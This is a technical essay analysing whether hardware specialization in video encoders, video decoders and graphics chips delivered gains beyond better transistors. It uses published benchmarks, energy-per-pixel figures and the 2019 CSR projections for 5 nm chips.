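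The fractional search has to estimate the colours between pixels. It does so with a weighted sum of six neighbours:

x₋₂ − 5x₋₁ + 20x₀ + 20x₁ − 5x₂ + x₃

The result is divided by 32, the sum of the weights. The next sum along the row uses five of the same six pixels. With ordinary registers, the processor would have to move those five each time. The researchers instead used a six-place shift register. When a new pixel enters at one end, the others move along, and one circuit reads all six and computes the sum in a single cycle. The registers and arithmetic for this step used less than a thirtieth of the energy of the usual method.

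Entropy coding needed a different approach because it has little arithmetic to do in parallel. The researchers rewrote its main loop, combined several decisions into single instructions, and cut the coding of each symbol to five instructions. These changes made entropy coding 17 times as fast and 8 times as energy-efficient. It had used only 1.7% of the encoder's original energy, but leaving it unimproved would have limited the whole encoder's efficiency gain to 59-fold (100 ÷ 1.7).

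| Version of the encoder | Energy efficiency compared with the start | Remaining gap to the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Four plain processors | 1 | 500 times |
| With general-purpose improvements | 10 | 50 times |
| With task-specific instructions and storage | 160 | About 3 times |

The final version was as fast as the ASIC and took up a similar area. In the two motion-search stages, arithmetic now used 35% to 40% of the energy. Eliminating the rest would make the design 2.5 to 3 times as efficient, about enough to match the ASIC, although an ASIC also needs some registers and control.

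Hameed and colleagues partly accept that they had built an ASIC inside a processor, since each stage needed two or three special hardware units, but they point out that designers keep the processor's software tools and can still change the program. The result also shows that running instructions accounts for little of the 500-fold gap. A processor that still fetches instructions needs only about three times the energy of an ASIC once its storage and arithmetic fit the task.

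Other tasks can gain much less from dedicated hardware. A floating-point operation, which handles fractions and a wide range of values, uses about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video, so the processor's overhead makes up less of the total. If most of a program's energy goes to fetching data from memory, an ASIC has little advantage unless its designers also change the algorithm or the memory system.

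### Google's video coding unit

YouTube has to convert each upload into several resolutions and codecs so that it plays on old phones and new televisions. Google used ordinary servers for this until it designed its own chip, the video coding unit (VCU). Each chip has ten encoder cores for H.264 and VP9, and each core can encode 4K (3840 × 2160) video at up to 60 frames per second. Like the customized processors of 2010, the cores keep the pixels for motion search in local storage. They still read so much from external memory that memory bandwidth was the tightest limit on the design.

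Google built hardware only for the parts of video processing that needed the most computation and were unlikely to change. It left the software that decides how many bits each frame gets on the server because engineers expected to keep changing it.

Ranganathan and colleagues compared the VCU with a server containing two Intel Skylake processors, using a public set of 15 test videos. The table gives speed in millions of pixels per second. Cost includes the hardware and three years of operating expenses, mostly electricity.

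| System | H.264 speed | VP9 speed | H.264 speed per unit of cost | VP9 speed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Skylake CPUs | 714 | 154 | 1 | 1 |
| Server with four Nvidia T4 GPUs | 2,484 | Not given | 1.5 | Not given |
| Server with 8 VCUs | 5,973 | 6,122 | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| Server with 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0 | 33.3 |

VP9 is much slower than H.264 in software, but the VCU handles both at about the same speed. Its speed advantage over the CPUs is therefore larger for VP9 (about 99-fold) than for H.264 (about 21-fold). Google's headline claim of 20 to 33 times better efficiency refers to cost and applies only to VP9.

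Per watt, the VCU system did 6.7 times as much work as the CPUs for H.264 and 68.9 times as much for VP9. The VP9 test produced several resolutions from each input and the H.264 test only one, which may explain part of the gap between the two gains. The researchers also subtracted the CPUs' idle power, which makes the CPUs look more efficient than they would if their total power were counted.

Even so, 6.7 is far below 500. The Skylake processors were much newer than the Pentium 4, with wider instructions, and Google measured a whole system, including a server and its memory. The VCU also searches more thoroughly than a small camera encoder would. Google doesn't break the figure down, so we can't tell how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

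At first, the VCU's H.264 files were 11.5% larger than those of good software encoders at the same picture quality, and its VP9 files were 18% larger, partly because a hardware pipeline can't easily use every trick that software can. Its VP9 files were still 30% smaller than H.264 files made in software. After deployment, Google kept improving the software that allocates bits, and the VCU's files eventually became smaller than those of software encoders at the same quality. This would count as a design gain under CSR, although the chip itself didn't change.

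### Meta's video processor

Meta announced its first video chip, the Meta Scalable Video Processor (MSVP), in 2023. Like Google's VCU, it encodes H.264 and VP9. Both companies designed their own encoders but bought finished decoders. Meta bought its decoder because its schedule was tight and it is difficult to check that a decoder follows each standard exactly.

Meta reports that a server with 12 MSVP modules was about 9 times as fast for H.264 and 50 times as fast for VP9 as software running on a server with the same Intel Xeon CPU and no modules. The test used 83 videos in six resolutions at eight quality settings. The gain in energy efficiency also depends on how much power each server drew. Each module uses about 10 watts, so the 12 add around 120 watts.

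MSVP's video quality compares more favourably with software than Google's first results did. By one common measure, its H.264 files were better than those from the "slow" setting of x264, a widely used software encoder. For VP9, it fell between the two slower settings of the software encoder libvpx. The chip can't adapt its search path as flexibly as software, but it can examine many blocks and positions at once. Entropy coding makes this harder too, because choosing between two options requires the number of bits each would take, and the exact number depends on everything coded before. MSVP uses an estimate instead, so that it can evaluate the options in parallel.

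MSVP also shows why encoders are hard to compare over time. At 10 watts, it processes 4K video at 60 frames per second in its standard mode and at 15 in its best mode, or about 20 to 80 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per input pixel. The ASIC in the 2010 experiment needed only about 4, even on a 90 nm process. MSVP uses more energy per pixel because it makes several output versions of each video, checks their quality and searches much harder for ways to save bits, which a comparison of pixels per joule leaves out.

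### Later generations

Meta left AV1 encoding to its next chip. According to an article in SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, a second generation of MSVP already allows Meta to use AV1 widely for short videos, but the article also calls that generation "upcoming". *Google New Custom Silicon Replaces 10 Million Intel CPUs*, another SemiAnalysis article, reported that Google was close to deploying a second VCU with AV1. Neither claim includes an energy measurement. MSVP was still part of Meta's video system in 2026, according to *FFmpeg at Meta* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of a post by Meta's engineers.

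AV1 takes more computation than VP9, so a chip that encodes it could have a larger advantage over software than the first VCU had with VP9. But most of that advantage would come from moving another task from software to hardware. Testing whether designers are still improving their circuits would require comparing the old and new chips on the same codec, at the same picture quality and file size.

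## Did video decoder chips stop improving except through manufacturing?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that video decoder chips had largely stopped improving except through manufacturing. The fastest decoder in their 2019 paper processes 64 times as many pixels per second as the oldest, but its CSR is below one, meaning that better transistors alone should have delivered at least that much. However, the oldest chip decodes H.264, while the fastest decodes its successor, HEVC, which takes about twice as much work per pixel. If that extra work is counted, designers contributed perhaps a doubling of performance in ten years, rather than nothing, and somewhat more for energy efficiency.

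### The twelve decoders

The sample is 12 chips that engineers described in journals or at conferences. The baseline is a 180 nm chip from 2006. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *A 160K Gates/4.5 KB SRAM H.264 Video Decoder for HDTV Applications*, report that it used 320 milliwatts to decode 1080p high-definition video (about 1920 × 1080 pixels) at 30 frames per second. That is 5.1 nanojoules per pixel.

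The fastest chip, made on a 40 nm process, can decode 8K video (7680 × 4320) at up to 120 frames per second (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2017, *An 8K H.265/HEVC Video Decoder Chip With a New System Pipeline Design*). The most energy-efficient, a 28 nm chip for televisions that decodes VP9 and several other standards, uses 0.19 nanojoules per pixel (Chen, Chao and colleagues, 2016, *A 2.6mm2 0.19nJ/pixel VP9 and multi-standard decoder LSI*).

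Fuchs and Wentzlaff report a best improvement of 34 times in pixels per joule. The two published figures above give only 27 times, so they may have used a different operating mode for one of the chips. For the best chips, CSR ended below one in both speed and energy efficiency.

The 8K chip has about 36 times as many transistors as the baseline, so it decodes 1.8 times as many pixels per second with each transistor. Its CSR is still below one because the model also includes a speed gain from newer transistors. But a decoder only needs to keep up with the video. At 30 frames per second, it has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and finishing early doesn't improve the picture. Designers can use faster transistors to lower the voltage instead, which saves energy but doesn't increase throughput. The speed of a published decoder therefore depends heavily on the screen resolution its designers targeted.

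Some of the 12 chips also do more than decode. *A 0.5 nJ/Pixel 4 K H.265/HEVC Codec LSI* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes one that also encodes and supports 14 video formats. Another is a complete set-top box chip for 3D television. The extra circuits in these chips increase the transistor count without decoding any more pixels, which lowers CSR.

### HEVC needs more work for each pixel

Two chips from the middle of the sample show how much the video standard affects energy use. *A 59.5mW Scalable/Multi-View Video Decoder Chip for Quad/3D Full HDTV* (Chuang, Tsung and colleagues, 2010) presented a 90 nm chip for H.264. Three years later, *A 249Mpixel/s HEVC Video-Decoder Chip for Quad Full HD Applications* (Huang, Tikekar and colleagues, 2013) presented a 40 nm chip for a draft of HEVC. The newer chip used slightly more energy per pixel, even though its transistors were much better.

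| Decoder | Standard | Node | Million pixels per second | Power | Energy per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | H.264 | 180 nm | 62 | 320 mW | 5.1 nJ |
| Chuang and colleagues | H.264 | 90 nm | 212 | 59.5 mW | 0.28 nJ |
| Huang and colleagues | HEVC (draft) | 40 nm | 249 | 76 mW | 0.31 nJ |
| Zhou and colleagues | HEVC | 40 nm | 3,981 | 690 mW | 0.17 nJ |

The last row assumes that the chip drew 690 mW at full speed. That is the highest power Fuchs and Wentzlaff found for it.

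HEVC compresses video into about half as many bits as H.264 by using more elaborate predictions. Its blocks can be up to 64 × 64 pixels, 16 times the area of H.264's largest, and need correspondingly larger buffers on the chip. To predict a 4 × 4 block from a position between pixels, an H.264 decoder reads a patch of 9 × 9 pixels from an earlier frame. HEVC uses a longer filter and needs 11 × 11, or 49% more pixels. Huang and colleagues calculated that HEVC's largest transform takes 8 times as much logic and 16 times as much memory as H.264's.

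The larger buffers affect CSR too. The 2006 chip has 4.5 kilobytes of on-chip memory, the 2010 chip has 9 and the first HEVC chip has 124. If each logic gate takes four transistors and each bit of memory takes six, the 2010 chip has 2.4 times as many transistors as the baseline and decodes 3.4 times as many pixels per second. The HEVC chip has 10 times as many transistors as the baseline, two-thirds of them in memory, and decodes 4 times as many pixels per second. CSR counts all of those transistors as additional capacity, although the HEVC standard made much of that memory necessary.

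MediaTek's *4K HEVC Implementation* estimates that HEVC decoding is 2.1 times as complex as H.264 decoding. MediaTek sells decoder hardware, so its estimate is not independent, but a rough comparison of power use gives a similar ratio. *A 446.6K-gates 0.55–1.2V H.265/HEVC decoder*, posted on the hardware site OpenCores in 2014, describes a 90 nm chip that uses 36.9 mW to decode 1080p HEVC video at 30 frames per second. That is 1.8 times the 20.8 mW that the 90 nm chip by Chuang and colleagues uses to decode H.264 at the same resolution and frame rate, though the chips come from different teams and may not have run at the same voltage.

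AV1 and VVC (HEVC's successor) came out after all 12 chips, so they don't affect the sample. A decoder for either standard would need its own correction. Meta's rule of thumb that each generation of codecs takes ten times as much computation probably far overstates the increase for decoders. Going from MPEG-2, the standard for early digital television, to H.264 made decoding only about 4 times as complex, according to a survey cited in *A 0.7-V 1.8-mW H.264/AVC 720p Video Decoder* (Sze, Finchelstein and colleagues, 2009).

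### CSR with the extra work included

A simple correction multiplies CSR by the ratio of work per pixel:

corrected CSR = CSR × (work per pixel in the new standard ÷ work per pixel in the old)

Multiplying by MediaTek's ratio of 2.1 puts any HEVC decoder with a CSR above 0.48 ahead of the 2006 baseline. The available figures set rough bounds for the 8K chip. Its CSR in speed was below 1. Fuchs and Wentzlaff use 400 MHz as the clock speed for future decoders, and the baseline ran at 120 MHz. If the 8K chip ran no faster than 400 MHz, its physical potential was at most 36 × 400 ÷ 120 = 120 times the baseline's, so its CSR was at least 64 ÷ 120 = 0.53. Multiplying both bounds by 2.1 gives a corrected CSR between 1.1 and 2.1.

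So the correction turns a slight decline into a modest gain. Over ten years, the work done per second rose about 134-fold (64 × 2.1), or about seven doublings. Designers contributed at most one of those doublings, about the same as in the first years of mining ASICs.

The same correction matters more for energy. By the usual rule for switching energy, the 2006 design moved to newer transistors should use about

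5.1 nJ × (node ÷ 180 nm) × (voltage ÷ 1.8 V)²

per pixel. Dividing this by what a chip actually used gives a crude CSR. The table uses the 2010 chip's figure for 1080p video, 0.33 nJ, because the baseline also decoded 1080p.

| Decoder | Node and voltage | Expected | Actual | Crude CSR | Corrected for HEVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, 2010 | 90 nm, 1.0 V | 0.79 nJ | 0.33 nJ | 2.4 | 2.4 |
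| Huang and colleagues, 2013 | 40 nm, 0.9 V | 0.28 nJ | 0.31 nJ | 0.93 | 1.95 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2017 | 40 nm, 0.9 V (assumed) | 0.28 nJ | 0.17 nJ | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The first row needs no correction for the video standard, so it is the strongest evidence of a design gain. Chuang and colleagues made a similar comparison with two other H.264 decoders from the sample. Scaled to 90 nm, the 2007 chip would use 49.2 mW for 1080p video at 30 frames per second and the 2009 chip would use 64.4 mW, compared with 20.8 mW for their own chip.

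The designers reported that their chip would have needed 194 mW for 4K video without any optimization. Caching pixels from earlier frames reduced this to 153 mW, and parallel circuits that reuse data reduced it to 120 mW. Skipping filters and memory accesses that would not change the picture lowered it to 99 mW, and switching off idle circuits lowered it to 59.5 mW. None of these savings required better transistors, but a designer can't make the same savings again on the next chip.

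This crude scaling credits design with more of the improvement than the 2019 paper's model does. It gives the 8K chip a CSR of 1.6 before any correction, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff found values below one for the best chips. A CSR this close to one depends heavily on the estimate of how much gain to expect from the transistors alone. The corrected design gain in energy is at most about 2 with the paper's model and 3.4 with the crude scaling. Even 3.4 is less than two of the six doublings, so better transistors still account for most of the improvement.

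### HEVC decoders on the same node

Comparing the two HEVC chips in the table avoids most of these problems because they implement nearly the same standard on the same 40 nm node. The later chip is 16 times as fast and uses 43% less energy per pixel. It therefore decodes 1.8 times as many pixels per joule, a gain of about 20% a year over the three years between the chips' first presentations.

Zhou and colleagues report similar gains for their 8K chip over earlier decoders. After adjustment for differences between the chips, it was 31% to 55% more energy efficient and had 3.1 to 3.6 times the throughput for the same area. Much of the improvement came from the pipeline. HEVC's blocks vary widely in size, so a pipeline built for the largest ones needs big buffers and often leaves circuits idle. The 8K chip moves data between its stages in pieces of varying size, which saves memory and keeps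 the stages busy.

Part of this gain was probably catching up, because Huang and colleagues' chip was the first to decode 4K HEVC video and was built for a draft of the standard. A new standard seems to affect decoders as a new manufacturing node affected mining chips. New standards also give decoder designers something new to optimize every few years, whereas Bitcoin's hash function is fixed.

In a set of slides, Jinjia Zhou, one of the 8K chip's designers, gives the H.264 record as 1,990 million pixels per second in 2012 and the 8K chip's speed as 3,981 million in 2016. These speeds match the 32-fold and 64-fold points in the 2019 paper. Measured in pixels, throughput therefore appears only to have doubled in those four years, although the work done per second rose about fourfold.

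### Low voltage in a chip outside the sample

The sample does not include a 65 nm H.264 decoder that used far less energy per pixel than any of the 12 decoders it covers. Sze and colleagues measured the chip's power at 1.8 mW when decoding 720p video at 30 frames per second, or 0.065 nJ per pixel. The 90 nm chip by Chuang and colleagues used five times as much energy per pixel.

The lower voltage, 0.7 V instead of 1.0 V, accounts for a factor of 2, and the newer node accounts for roughly another 1.4. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the design and the easier task. The task is easier because the chip handles only the Baseline profile of H.264, which has a simpler set of tools than the High profile on the 90 nm chip.

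To run at 0.7 V, the chip had to finish each frame in fewer clock cycles, because its transistors switch more slowly. Sze and colleagues did this in several ways:

- They duplicated the circuits that limited the speed. One interpolator, which estimates values between pixels, handles the even rows of small blocks and another handles the odd rows.
- They processed brightness and colour mostly in separate pipelines that run at the same time.
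- They put short queues between the stages, so that one slow block doesn't hold up the whole decoder. In simulations, longer queues improved speed by up to 45%.
- They gave the memory controller its own voltage and clock, because it needed more cycles than the other circuits and would have forced the whole chip to run faster.
- They designed memory cells with eight transistors instead of the usual six, because ordinary cells fail at such low voltages.

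The duplicated circuits added less than 3% to the decoder's area because only a few of its stages were too slow. In simulated mining servers, by contrast, cutting the voltage by about a fifth took more than twice as much silicon.

Leaving out one chip weakens the sample as evidence of a limit, though it doesn't overturn the trend. Several decoders in the sample were built for 4K or 8K television, where designers cared most about reaching the required speed. A chip designed to run on a phone battery is better evidence of how little energy decoding can take.

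### Memory outside the chip

The energy figures above exclude the separate memory chip (DRAM) that holds earlier frames. For 4K video at 30 frames per second, the decoder by Huang and colleagues uses 76 mW, and they calculated that its DRAM uses another 219 mW. *4K Ultra HD Video Decoder for H.265/HEVC*, a project page on the same chip, gives 1.19 nJ per pixel for the whole system, nearly four times what the decoder uses by itself.

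The designers added a 16-kilobyte cache that keeps recently used pixels on the chip. The cache cut the memory traffic for prediction by 67% and saved 122 mW of DRAM power, more than the whole decoder uses. But a comparison based on the chip alone leaves out that saving and counts only the cache's added transistors and slightly higher power use. A change that makes the complete device much more efficient can therefore lower CSR.

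H.264 designers also reduced memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues used a cache to cut the pixel data read for prediction from 996 to 588 megabytes per second at 4K (4.7 to 2.8 bytes per decoded pixel). They also reordered memory requests to avoid delays. Together, these changes cut the memory time used for prediction by 76%. The low-voltage chip reduced its total traffic from over 2 to 1.25 gigabits per second. Sze and colleagues estimated that a new type of low-power DRAM could handle this using about 1 mW, while ordinary DRAM would need hundreds of milliwatts for high-definition video. Most of that power saving would come from a better memory chip and wouldn't appear in the decoder's CSR.

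### The projection for 5 nm

Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that 5 nm decoders could reach 3 to 130 times the throughput of the best chip in the sample and 1.2 to 14 times its energy efficiency. The lower figures come from the logarithmic curve and the higher ones from the straight line. The throughput projection assumes a 16-square-millimetre chip with a 7-watt power limit, ten times the 8K chip's power, and the efficiency projection assumes a 1.68-square-millimetre chip.

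The paper's charts show somewhat different limits. The energy chart is labelled in megapixels per joule, but only gigapixels per joule match the published figures for the chips, so the table uses gigapixels.

| | Logarithmic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput limit, million pixels per second | 16,100 | 408,700 |
| Compared with the 8K chip | 4 times | 103 times |
| Energy limit, gigapixels per joule | 8.9 | 30.3 |
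| The same in nanojoules per pixel | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| Compared with the 8K chip | 1.5 times | 5.3 times |

The low-voltage chip from 2009, built on a 65 nm process, used 0.065 nJ per pixel, well below the lower energy limit of 0.11 nJ that was calculated later. Even if the chart's units mean something else, the chip is nearly three times as efficient as the best figure in the sample, while the logarithmic curve allows only a 1.2-fold gain. The chip decodes a simpler version of H.264, which might explain some of this, but hardly a factor of two or more, and HEVC decoders do more work per pixel. The logarithmic curve underestimated gains in energy efficiency, as it did for mining chips.

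The upper energy limit may still hold, but there is too little evidence on newer decoders to test it. Decoders are now usually small blocks inside phone, television and computer processors, and the power of the whole processor is a poor measure of the power one block uses. Google's and Meta's video chips don't help either, because both companies bought their decoders and published results mainly for encoding. A fair test would need a 5 nm decoder's own power, throughput, voltage and memory traffic when decoding H.264 or HEVC.

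The upper throughput limit of 408,700 million pixels per second may never be tested. A chip that fast could decode about 200 streams of 8K video at 60 frames per second, and a television needs only one. If makers don't build such a chip, the reason could be a lack of customers rather than a limit on what designers can do.

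## Did graphics chips reach a plateau, and what moved them off it?

Graphics chips did reach a plateau in ordinary games, and they still seem to be on it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that frame rates rose by a factor of 13 to 16 between 65 nm and 16 nm chips, while CSR rose by a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. Later chips are much faster, but they produce fewer frames per second per transistor than the best 16 nm gaming chip. The big advances since 2018 have come from work that older chips had no circuits for, such as tracing rays of light and running neural networks that fill in missing pixels and frames. Whether graphics chips have left the plateau therefore depends partly on whether filling in those pixels and frames counts as the same work as rendering them.

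### From fixed circuits to shader programs

A game describes its scene as triangles, often millions of them. The usual way to draw them is called rasterization:

1. Multiply the position of each corner, or vertex, by a 4 × 4 matrix to find where it falls on the screen. This takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions.
2. Find the pixels inside the triangle. For a pixel at (x, y) and an edge from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁), compute (x − x₀)(y₁ − y₀) − (y − y₀)(x₁ − x₀). The sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. If all three edges give the same sign, the pixel is inside.
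3. Look up the pixel's colour in a picture of the surface, called a texture, usually as a weighted average of the four nearest points.
4. Adjust the colour for light and shadow.
5. Compare the pixel's distance from the viewer with the distance already stored for that spot, and keep whichever is nearer.

The gaming cards of the mid-1990s had a fixed-function unit for each step they handled and left the vertex calculations to the CPU. Nvidia's GeForce 256 (1999) took over those calculations and the lighting, still with fixed circuits. Game developers could choose among the built-in lighting options but couldn't write their own.

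That changed in 2001, when the GeForce 3 let developers supply a short program, called a shader, to run on each vertex. Within about two years, they could write flexible shaders for pixels too. But vertices and pixels still had separate processors, and a chip with 8 for vertices and 24 for pixels left some of them idle whenever a scene needed a different mix. In 2006 Nvidia replaced both kinds with identical cores that could run any shader. This design, called Tesla, is the oldest architecture (a basic design shared by a family of chips) in the 2019 comparison.

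For about ten years, graphics chips became less specialized. Developers kept inventing new ways to light a scene, so a fixed lighting circuit would soon have been out of date. The other steps changed much less, and chips still have fixed circuits for several of them. Tom's Hardware's *Saying goodbye to Nvidia's retired GeForce GTX 1080 Ti* lists 3,584 programmable cores on that 2017 card, alongside 224 texture units for step 3 and 88 output units for step 5. The programmable cores also made GPUs useful for mining and AI.

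### Circuits for rays and matrices

Rasterization handles each triangle separately, so it cannot directly compute the shadows one object casts on another or the reflections in a mirror. Ray tracing computes them by following each ray of light through the scene to the first triangle it hits. Testing each ray against a million triangles would take far too long, so software sorts the triangles into nested boxes. If a ray misses a box, the chip can skip everything inside. With two smaller boxes in each box, a million triangles need about 20 levels, and a typical ray needs dozens of tests instead of a million.

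Shader cores trace rays inefficiently because they apply the same instruction to a group of rays (32 on Nvidia's chips). Neighbouring rays soon enter different boxes, so some have to wait while the rest continue. A ray-tracing unit is a fixed-function circuit that tests rays against boxes and triangles and sends the hit to a shader, which works out the colour.

A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies two small matrices and adds a third:

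D = A × B + C

One operation on 4 × 4 matrices performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic, and games use these networks to improve the picture.

Nvidia added tensor cores and ray-tracing units to its gaming cards in 2018 with the RTX 20 series. The full version of its largest chip had 4,608 shader cores, 576 tensor cores and 72 ray-tracing units, according to the German site Notebookcheck. The shader cores still controlled the work, so this was a partial return to specialization, for two tasks that had become stable enough for dedicated hardware.

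The new units took up silicon that ordinary games didn't use. The RTX 2080 is a 12 nm card, and the 2019 paper groups 16 nm and 12 nm together when it estimates transistor counts. The card has 13% more transistors than the GTX 1080 Ti, but the review site TechSpot found it only 6% faster at 1440p (2560 × 1440 pixels) and 3% faster at 4K. TechSpot expects the RTX 2080 to be about 20% faster in more recent games.

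Ray-tracing units can make games with ray tracing much faster. In TechSpot's tests, Nvidia's RTX 5080 was 8% faster than AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX in games without ray tracing at 4K, and nearly 80% faster with ray tracing at 1080p. AMD's card also has circuits for testing boxes and triangles, but its shader cores have to manage the path from box to box. Some of the gap may also come from games that developers tuned for Nvidia's hardware. The GTX 1080 Ti, which has no ray-tracing units, can't run *Doom: The Dark Ages* or *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle*.

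### Frame rates from 2011 to 2017

Fuchs and Wentzlaff combined published results for 24 games with their database of GPU datasheets. For each game, they fitted one curve to the frame rates of more than 20 cards, from cheap to expensive, and another to the cards' CSR. The table shows how far each curve rose over six years in the five tests the paper presents in detail.

| Test | Frame rate | CSR, frame rate | Frames per joule | CSR, energy |
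|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crysis 3*, 1080p | 4.2 times | 0.95 | 4.7 times | 1.27 |
| *Battlefield 4*, 1080p | 4.6 times | 1.16 | 5.2 times | 0.99 |
| *Battlefield 4*, 1440p | 5.1 times | 1.14 | 5.6 times | 1.22 |
| *GTA V*, 1080p | 5.1 times | 1.27 | 6.0 times | 1.20 |
| *GTA V*, 1080p, slowest 1% of frames | 5.9 times | 1.44 | 7.5 times | 1.47 |

Frame rates grew by 27% to 34% a year. CSR grew by 6% a year at best and fell slightly in *Crysis 3*. The largest design gain was in the slowest frames, which players notice as stutter but an average frame rate can hide.

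Comparing architectures over a longer period is harder because few games run well on both a card from 2007 and one from 2017. When two architectures had at least five games in common, Fuchs and Wentzlaff took the geometric mean of the frame-rate ratios:

gain = (ratio in game 1 × ratio in game 2 × … × ratio in game N)^(1/N)

If a new card is twice as fast as an old one in one game and eight times as fast in another, the geometric mean of its gains is 4. Architectures with too few games in common are compared through a third that shares games with both. If B is three times as fast as A in the games they share, and C is four times as fast as B in other games, then C counts as 12 times as fast as A. If several such routes exist, the result is the geometric mean of their estimates.

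This method is weak because a card's lead depends on the age of the games tested. In TechSpot's 2020 tests, the RTX 3080 was 58% faster than the GTX 1080 Ti at 1440p. In a later test with much newer games, it was 111% faster. Its speed relative to the older card rose by a third, from 1.58 to 2.11 times, with no change to the hardware, presumably because developers write for the cards that are current at the time. That shift is about as large as most of the CSR gains in the table, so a CSR of 1.3 is hard to tell from no gain.

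From 65 nm to 16 nm, frame rates rose by a factor of 13 to 16, while CSR rose by a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal architecture had about the same CSR as the 65 nm Tesla. In their SIGARCH post, the two engineers attribute the pattern to parallelism. Since each pixel can have its own core, designers mostly used extra transistors to add cores, and a limit on power will eventually stop that too.

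CSR also fell each time an architecture was the first on a new node. These chips were faster than their predecessors, but by less than their transistors allowed. If a node doubles a chip's potential and the frame rate rises 1.6 times, CSR drops to 0.8 times its previous value. The paper's example is Fermi, Nvidia's first large design at 40 nm. Nvidia sold even the fastest of the first Fermi cards, the GTX 480, with 32 of its 512 cores switched off, which shows how hard it was to make such a large chip on a new process. Later architectures on the same node recovered the loss, much as later mining chips did at 28 nm and 5 nm.

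### Kepler and Maxwell on the same 28 nm process

Comparing two architectures on the same node helps separate the effect of chip design from that of better transistors, because their transistors are nearly the same. Nvidia's Kepler (2012) and Maxwell (2014) both used TSMC's 28 nm process, and the first Maxwell chip had almost the same features as Kepler, so little besides the architecture had changed.

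*The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 750 Ti and GTX 750 Review* (Smith and Ganesh T S, 2014) confirmed Nvidia's claim that Maxwell had doubled performance per watt. The GTX 750 Ti was nearly twice as fast as the Kepler-based GTX 650 and nearly three times as fast as the GT 640, which was the fastest card in Nvidia's earlier series to need no extra power cable. An improvement this big had previously needed a new manufacturing process.

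Nvidia made the chip about 25% larger and used the space much better. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 750 Ti Maxwell GPU Review*, Maxwell has five multiprocessors (groups of cores with shared control circuits) where the comparable Kepler chip has two. Each Maxwell group has fewer cores, so the total rose only from 384 to 640, or 1.67 times. Nvidia also claims that each core does 35% more work in games limited by shader speed. Together, these two increases would make the chip 2.25 times as fast, a little above the measured gain.

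Each core did more because Nvidia split the multiprocessors into partitions, each with its own cores and control. In Kepler, more of the cores shared control, which took extra circuitry and sometimes left cores idle. Nvidia also enlarged the on-chip cache from 256 kilobytes to 2 megabytes, so the chip fetched less data from outside memory.

Maxwell delivered about 1.6 times as many frames per second for each square millimetre, and about twice as many frames per joule. That doubling is bigger than the gain in CSR that the 2019 paper found between 65 nm and 16 nm. Both findings can be true, because CSR dropped again when Nvidia moved to 16 nm, and the doubling comes from small, cheap chips that may not represent the rest. But the doubling shows that designers in a mature field can still find a large improvement without better transistors.

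### GeForce 40 and GeForce 50

Nvidia gained much less the next time two generations shared a manufacturing process. The GeForce 40 series (2022) and the GeForce 50 series (2025) both use a TSMC process that Nvidia calls 4N. Nvidia describes it as a 4 nm process, but TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition Review* identifies it as a 5 nm one.

The RTX 5080 and RTX 4080 Super are the closest match. Their chips measure 378 and 379 square millimetres, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition review* lists 45.6 and 45.9 billion transistors. In TechSpot's tests of 17 games, the RTX 5080 was 11% faster at 4K, 4% faster at 1440p and no faster at 1080p.

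The RTX 5090 differs from the RTX 4090 mainly in size. Its chip is 23% larger and has 33% more cores, and TechSpot found it 27% faster at 4K. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* also found a 27% gain, along with about 28% higher power consumption.

| New card compared with old | Frame rate | Die area | Frame rate per mm² | Frames per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 750 Ti and GTX 650 (28 nm) | nearly 2 times | 1.25 times | about 1.6 times | about 2 times |
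| RTX 5080 and RTX 4080 Super (4N) | 1.11 times at 4K | the same | 1.11 times | 0.99 to 1.28 times |
| RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 (4N) | 1.27 times at 4K | 1.23 times | 1.03 times | about the same |

The range for the RTX 5080 is wide because power can be counted in two ways. The card is rated at 360 watts, up from 320 for the older card, and by that measure its efficiency at 4K didn't improve. But when TechSpot measured actual power use at 1440p, the new card used 4% to 19% less than the older one while running 4% faster. Part of the 11% speed gain at 4K also comes from new memory chips, which deliver 30% more data per second, rather than from the design of the graphics chip.

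Other tests also found that the RTX 5090 was about as efficient as the RTX 4090. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5090 Review* measured the power of the card alone in 12 games at 1440p, and found slightly less performance per watt than the RTX 4090 and 8% less than the RTX 4080 Super. The RTX 5090's lead over the RTX 4090 shrinks considerably when both use the same amount of power, according to Notebookcheck's *RTX 5090 vs RTX 4090 tested at same power level*. TechSpot's results at 4K were a little better. In three demanding games, the RTX 5090 was 25% to 42% faster than the RTX 4090, and the CPU and card together used 37% to 41% more power.

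A new manufacturing process made a much bigger difference. The RTX 4090, built on 4N, was 60% faster at 4K than the RTX 3090 Ti, built on Samsung's 8 nm process.

With ray tracing on, the RTX 5080 was only 9% faster than the RTX 4080 Super at 4K, and the RTX 5090 was 17% faster than the RTX 4090 at 1440p, although ray-tracing units are newer and might have been expected to improve more quickly. The gap between the flagships was larger at heavier settings, up to 45% in *Black Myth: Wukong* without upscaling, though at just 64 frames per second. By most of these figures, the jump in performance from adding ray-tracing units was over by 2025.

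### The projection for 5 nm

The 2019 paper projected that 5 nm graphics chips would reach at most 1.4 to 2.5 times the performance of the best chip in its data and 1.4 to 1.7 times its energy efficiency. As with mining and video, the lower figures come from the logarithmic curve and the higher from the straight line. The performance limit is for a very large chip (815 square millimetres) with a 345-watt power limit and a 1.5 GHz clock. The efficiency limit is for a small chip of 40 square millimetres.

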